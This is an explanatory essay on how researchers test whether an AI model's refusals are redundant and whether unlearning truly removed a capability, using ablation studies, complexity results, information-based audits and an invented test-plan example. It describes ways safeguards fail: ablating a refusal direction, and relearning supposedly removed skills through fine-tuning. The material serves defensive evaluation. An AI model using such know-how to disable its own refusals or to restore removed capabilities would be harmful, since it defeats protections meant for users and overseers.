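To show that a behaviour is redundant, researchers have to find two pathways and check that each produces the behaviour while the other is disabled. They can't use this method to verify that a capability is gone, or that refusals will survive any small amount of damage, because those claims also cover pathways and weak points that nobody has found.

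### Disabling two groups together

In GPT-2 small, the importance of the three name movers and their eight known backups becomes clear only when researchers disable both groups. Gong and colleagues report that ablating the backups alone lowers the margin in the Mary-and-John task by 0.30, about as much as ablating the name movers alone, while ablating all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30. Even then, about half of the original margin remains and the model gets 71 per cent of the sentences right, so the eleven heads are not a cut set.

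Researchers could run this experiment only because they already knew which heads were the backups. Gong and colleagues developed a method called conditional co-ablation to find backups that nobody has listed. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and ablates every other head u twice, once while S is working and once after removing S. The head's score is the growth in its effect:

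score(u) = E(effect of ablating u without S) − E(effect of ablating u with S).

Each effect is a list of changes, one for the logit of every token in the vocabulary. E is the variance of these changes, weighted by the probability that the intact model gave each token. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and an ablation changes the first logit by 1 and the second by 0. The weighted average change is 0.8, so E is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If both logits change by 1, the token probabilities stay the same and E is 0.

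A backup head gets a high score because its effect grows when S is removed. A head that has the same effect with and without S scores zero, even if that effect is large.

### Why the intact model can be misleading

Gong and colleagues use a small example for their proof that a dormant backup can look useless in the intact model. Let q be 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal, and let a be the backup's activity, which is normally 1. The strength of some signal in the output is

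q + (1 − q)a.

While q is 1, the strength is 1 whatever the value of a, so neither ablating the backup nor slightly adjusting its activity changes the strength. A useless component that also has an activity of 1 but has no connection to the output gives exactly the same results on all these measurements. When q falls to 0, the strength becomes equal to a, so ablating the backup destroys the signal, while ablating the useless component still does nothing.

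Gong and colleagues also prove exactly what the change in a head's effect contains. Components interact when ablating them together has an effect that their separate effects don't add up to. For example, if ablating u alone costs nothing, ablating a name mover alone costs 0.1, and ablating both costs 0.5, the interaction between them is 0.4. In larger groups, the interaction is whatever remains after subtracting the effects of all the smaller groups within them. With I for an interaction,

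effect of u without S = effect of u with S + the sum of I(R and u) over every non-empty group R within S.

If S has three heads, the sum has seven terms, since u can interact with each head alone, with each of the three pairs, and with all three heads together. Every head added to S roughly doubles the number of terms. Conditional co-ablation measures the whole sum without measuring each term. But positive and negative interactions can cancel out, so a head that interacts strongly with S in several ways could still score close to zero.

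### How well the method finds backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether conditional co-ablation could identify eight known backups among 141 heads in GPT-2 small. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard importance score computed on the intact model. Ranking heads by their effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting their effect before the removal, gave 0.758.

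The result also depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the ones most like the name movers in depth and in how much removing them harmed and changed the output. When they used the 16 closest matches as the primary set, the average AUC fell to about 0.40. The method therefore does more than find heads that become important in any damaged model.

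Even so, a researcher would have to check many false leads, because only four of the eight known backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and about six were in the top twenty. Another measurement of the intact model improved on the 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output varied with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers measurements of one component at a time and a backup that is completely dormant, whereas real backups are already slightly active.

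Gong and colleagues next tested whether the heads they had found filled a gap in the known circuit. They kept the circuit's heads, ablated all the others, and measured how much removing the name movers lowered the margin. They compared this with the drop in the whole model and called the difference the circuit's incompleteness. It was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and 0.24 after they added the eight heads with the highest scores. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50.

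Low incompleteness doesn't prove that a researcher has found the right heads. The simpler ranking, which uses only effects after the removal, reduced incompleteness to 0.18, although only one of its top eight heads was a known backup. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, criticise an earlier version of the measure and give examples of incomplete circuits that become complete when a researcher removes components from them.

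The evidence from other models is weaker because nobody has a list of their backups. In eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed the four main induction heads together with the ten heads that scored highest. In every model, this did more damage than removing the induction heads with ten random heads, and it did 6.7 times as much on average across model families. But selecting the ten heads with either of two standard gradient-based scores, computed on the intact models, worked about equally well, at 6.6 and 6.9 times. The large advantage in GPT-2 small may therefore not carry over to other models and tasks.

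The method also needs a primary set of components to start from. For refusals, that could be the heads that normally write the refusal signal. After an attempt to remove a capability, a developer could start from the components that the edit disabled and look for others whose effects have grown. This would not reveal a pathway with no connection to the disabled components.

### Too many combinations to test

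GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. At the speed that Gong and colleagues report for ablating single heads, testing every group of three would take just under three hours. But the name movers and their backups are a group of eleven, and testing all of the about nine million billion groups of that size would take around six million years.

In larger models, testing even small groups takes a long time. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 178 million groups of three, and testing these would take about a year on one graphics processor. These figures don't include the model's neurons, which far outnumber its heads, or the infinitely many directions in its residual stream.

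A cleverer search can help, but probably not always. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the problem of deciding whether a network's output stays the same no matter which k or fewer of a given set of neurons are removed. They prove that this problem is coNP-complete for a single input and at least as hard for all inputs. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every large case of such problems in a reasonable time, and most believe that none exists.

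It is easier to prove that a network is fragile than that it is robust. One group of neurons whose loss changes the output is enough to prove fragility, and anyone can check the proof by removing that group. Robustness has, in general, no such short proof. Finding a small group whose loss changes the output is still hard. Adolfi and colleagues show that this problem is NP-complete for a single input and that finding even a good approximate solution is intractable in the worst case. They prove similar results for finding a small group of neurons that can produce the output alone. An earlier paper, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020), shows that finding the smallest such group can be harder still, even when each neuron has few connections.

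These results describe the worst case, and those of Adolfi and colleagues are for simple feed-forward networks. A trained language model could have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. An exact answer is also practical when there are only a few candidate components to test. Twenty heads have about a million possible subsets, and testing them all in GPT-2 small would take six hours at the speed above. The answer would be reliable for those twenty heads on the prompts tested, but it would not cover the rest of the network.

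### Shortcuts and proofs

A common shortcut is to remove components one at a time for as long as the behaviour survives. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how this can fail with a simple example in which one component carries the right answer and two others carry identical signals that cancel each other. Removing any one of the three spoils the output, so all of them look essential, even though removing the two cancelling components together leaves the answer intact.

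Hadad and colleagues prove that the shortcut finds a circuit with no unnecessary parts if adding components never breaks a working circuit. Language models don't always meet this condition, because adding an attention head that suppresses the right word can break a working circuit.

Under the same condition, pathways and cut sets determine each other, because every pathway shares a component with every cut set. A researcher with all the cut sets could find the smallest pathway by looking for the smallest group of components that overlaps with each of them. In practice, Hadad and colleagues searched for cut sets of at most three components, in small image-recognition networks.

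They also used formal verification, which can prove a statement about every input in a region instead of testing a sample. They checked whether a circuit's output stayed close to the whole network's when the input image changed slightly. Of the circuits chosen by testing samples, between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent passed, depending on the dataset. Circuits built with verification all passed and were only slightly larger, but each took an average of 3 to 50 minutes to find, instead of less than a second. Current verification tools can't handle large language models, so a developer can't yet get such a proof for a model's refusals.

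### Measuring what an unlearned model still reveals

An auditor can look for traces of the unwanted data in the model's activations instead of searching for pathways. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compare how well a model's activations before and after unlearning reveal whether a text belongs to the forget set, the data that the model should have lost.

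One way to audit unlearning is to compare the original model with the unlearned version and divide the information that the original reveals into two amounts. Information that only the original reveals counts as unlearned, and information that both versions reveal counts as residual. The residual information is called "redundant" because an auditor could obtain it from either version. This differs from functional redundancy, since a model with a single pathway can have a lot of residual information if the unlearning failed to change that pathway.

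To estimate the residual information, Goel and colleagues train two linear probes (simple classifiers), one on the last layer of the original model and one on the last layer of the unlearned model. The training pushes both probes to predict a text's label, which is whether it comes from the forget set, and to give the same predictions. The residual information is the uncertainty about this label before looking at the activations, minus the average uncertainty that remains with these matching predictions.

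One study tested five unlearning methods on invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. In Llama, the residual information was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting the forget set, and 0.08 bits after RMU. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits. If half of the texts came from the forget set and a probe were equally confident about each one, these values would correspond to the probe being right about 86, 67 and 53 per cent of the time, respectively.

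Residual information also helped predict which unlearned models an attacker could restore. One attack fine-tuned the models on a small amount of harmless data, and its success correlated with residual information at 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model family. For an attack that ablated a direction similar to a refusal direction, the correlation was 0.45 to 0.56. A standard test of whether a model has seen a text before correlated less with attack success in every comparison.

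A low score is much less informative than a high one. The estimate is a lower bound that covers only what a linear probe can read from the last layer, so information in an earlier layer or in another form could survive without raising the score. RMU had the lowest residual information of the five methods, but it failed Deeb and Roger's relearning test even on recently taught facts. The two studies used different facts, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to accept a low score as proof of removal.

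The audit also measures whether the model can recognise forgotten material, which is different from being able to answer questions about it. A model that replies "I don't know" only when asked about the forgotten authors must recognise them, whether or not it still knows facts about them.

The estimates are rough. Goel and colleagues' equations imply that the unlearned and residual amounts should add up to everything the original model revealed. This total should be the same for every method, since they all start from the same model, but in Llama it ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 bits for RMU. Goel and colleagues say the estimates can't certify unlearning, and they recommend treating a high score as a warning that it has failed.

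### A test plan

No single method can verify both redundancy and removal, but the following tests would make either claim much more convincing.

1. The developer writes down the claim before testing starts. It should name the behaviour, the prompts, the kind and amount of damage, and the result that would count as failure.
2. People who did not train the model search the finished version for pathways, then disable them separately and together. They repeat the search after each removal, since one round can miss a pathway or find a decoy. They also try several replacement values, because each kind of ablation applies a different and usually uncontrolled dose.
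3. The testers use kinds of damage that training did not include. If the model practised refusing without certain directions, its success without them mostly shows that the practice worked, and some of those directions may have been inactive anyway. Removing neurons, disguising requests and fine-tuning on harmful examples would each test something new.
4. To test removal, they measure how much training it takes to restore the capability and compare this with a model that never learned it. A capability that training had localised needs the same test after deletion, since some of it may have leaked into the remaining parameters.
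5. They check for side effects at every stage by measuring general abilities, refusals of harmless requests and the share of answers that are nonsense. They also apply random damage of the same size for comparison.

Checking for side effects can change how a tester interprets a result. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers with their known backups, the model's predictions on unrelated text changed by 0.09, measured by KL divergence. The change was 0.14 when they used the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation instead of the known backups, and 0.47 when they used the heads that had the largest effects after the removal of the name movers. A fall in performance from that last removal might come from general damage to the model, so it would be weaker evidence that those heads are backups.

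The fourth test is likely to be the most expensive, because the comparison model needs its own pretraining. Testers might be able to afford it only for a smaller version of the model, and would then have to assume the larger one behaves similarly.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer claims that a model has two pathways for refusing dangerous requests, through two sets of attention heads, A and B. The developer also claims to have removed a dangerous laboratory skill from the model. All the models and numbers in this example are invented.

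Outside testers send the model 1,000 dangerous requests, and it refuses 98 per cent of them. When they disable as many randomly chosen heads as A and B contain together, it still refuses 97 per cent. The testers then disable A alone, B alone, and both together. The table shows four results they might get, as the percentage of requests refused.

| A disabled | B disabled | Both disabled | What the testers could say |
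|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 94 | 6 | For most of these requests, either set is enough, so refusal is redundant against losing one of them. |
| 95 | 94 | 91 | Refusal survives this damage, but the testers have not shown that A and B are its pathways. Another pathway may exist, or the ablations may have missed. |
| 95 | 12 | 6 | Refusal depends on B, and A is not a spare. |
| 45 | 40 | 5 | Both sets contribute, but for most requests neither is enough alone. |

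In the first row, the model might refuse different requests when A is disabled than when B is, so the testers should compare the results request by request. Even without that comparison, they can calculate that the model refuses at least 95 + 94 − 100 = 89 per cent of the requests in both single tests. It still refuses at most 6 per cent when A and B are both disabled. Therefore, at least 89 − 6 = 83 per cent of the requests fit the pattern expected from redundancy, in which the model refuses when either A or B is disabled alone but not when both are.

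Researchers also need to read the answers. If disabling both sets made most answers nonsensical, the fall to 6 per cent could mean that the model had lost its ability to write, and the first row would no longer be evidence of two pathways for refusal.

Suppose the answers are coherent and the result is the one in the first row. The testers next look for a refusal direction to ablate, a kind of damage the developer had not used in training. If ablating one direction cuts refusals to 20 per cent, A and B probably both depend on it. The testers could then conclude that refusal is redundant against the loss of either set of heads but has a single point of failure in the residual stream. If refusals stay at 93 per cent, they could conclude that refusal also survived the ablation of the strongest direction they found, but not that it would survive the ablation of every direction or further training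 on harmful examples.

For the laboratory skill, the testers fine-tune the edited model on relevant material until it scores 60 per cent on a test, and do the same with a model that never learned the skill. They try several training settings on both models and keep the fastest. The model that never learned the skill needs 2,000 training steps on average, with runs ranging from 1,800 to 2,200.

| Steps the edited model needs | What the testers could say |
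|---|---|
| 150 | Something useful survived the edit, because relearning took 92.5 per cent fewer steps than learning from scratch. |
| 1,900 | With these training methods, the testers found no sign that the earlier knowledge helps. |
| 6,000 | The skill is harder to teach to the edited model than to one that never had it. |

If the edited model needs only 150 steps to relearn the skill, the developer can't claim to have removed it. The result doesn't show whether the edit suppressed the original pathway or missed a second one. To find out, testers would have to look for the components that produce the skill when it returns. If the edited model needs 6,000 steps, three times as many as the comparison model, the testers should teach both models a harmless new skill. If the edited model again takes three times as long, the edit has probably damaged its ability to learn in general. If it learns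 the harmless skill at the normal speed, the edit has made the dangerous skill in particular harder to learn.

The result of 1,900 steps is the best evidence of removal in the table, but it wouldn't show that no trace of the skill remains, since another way of training might bring it back faster. The model would also still be unsafe to release to someone with suitable training material, who could teach it the skill in about 2,000 steps.
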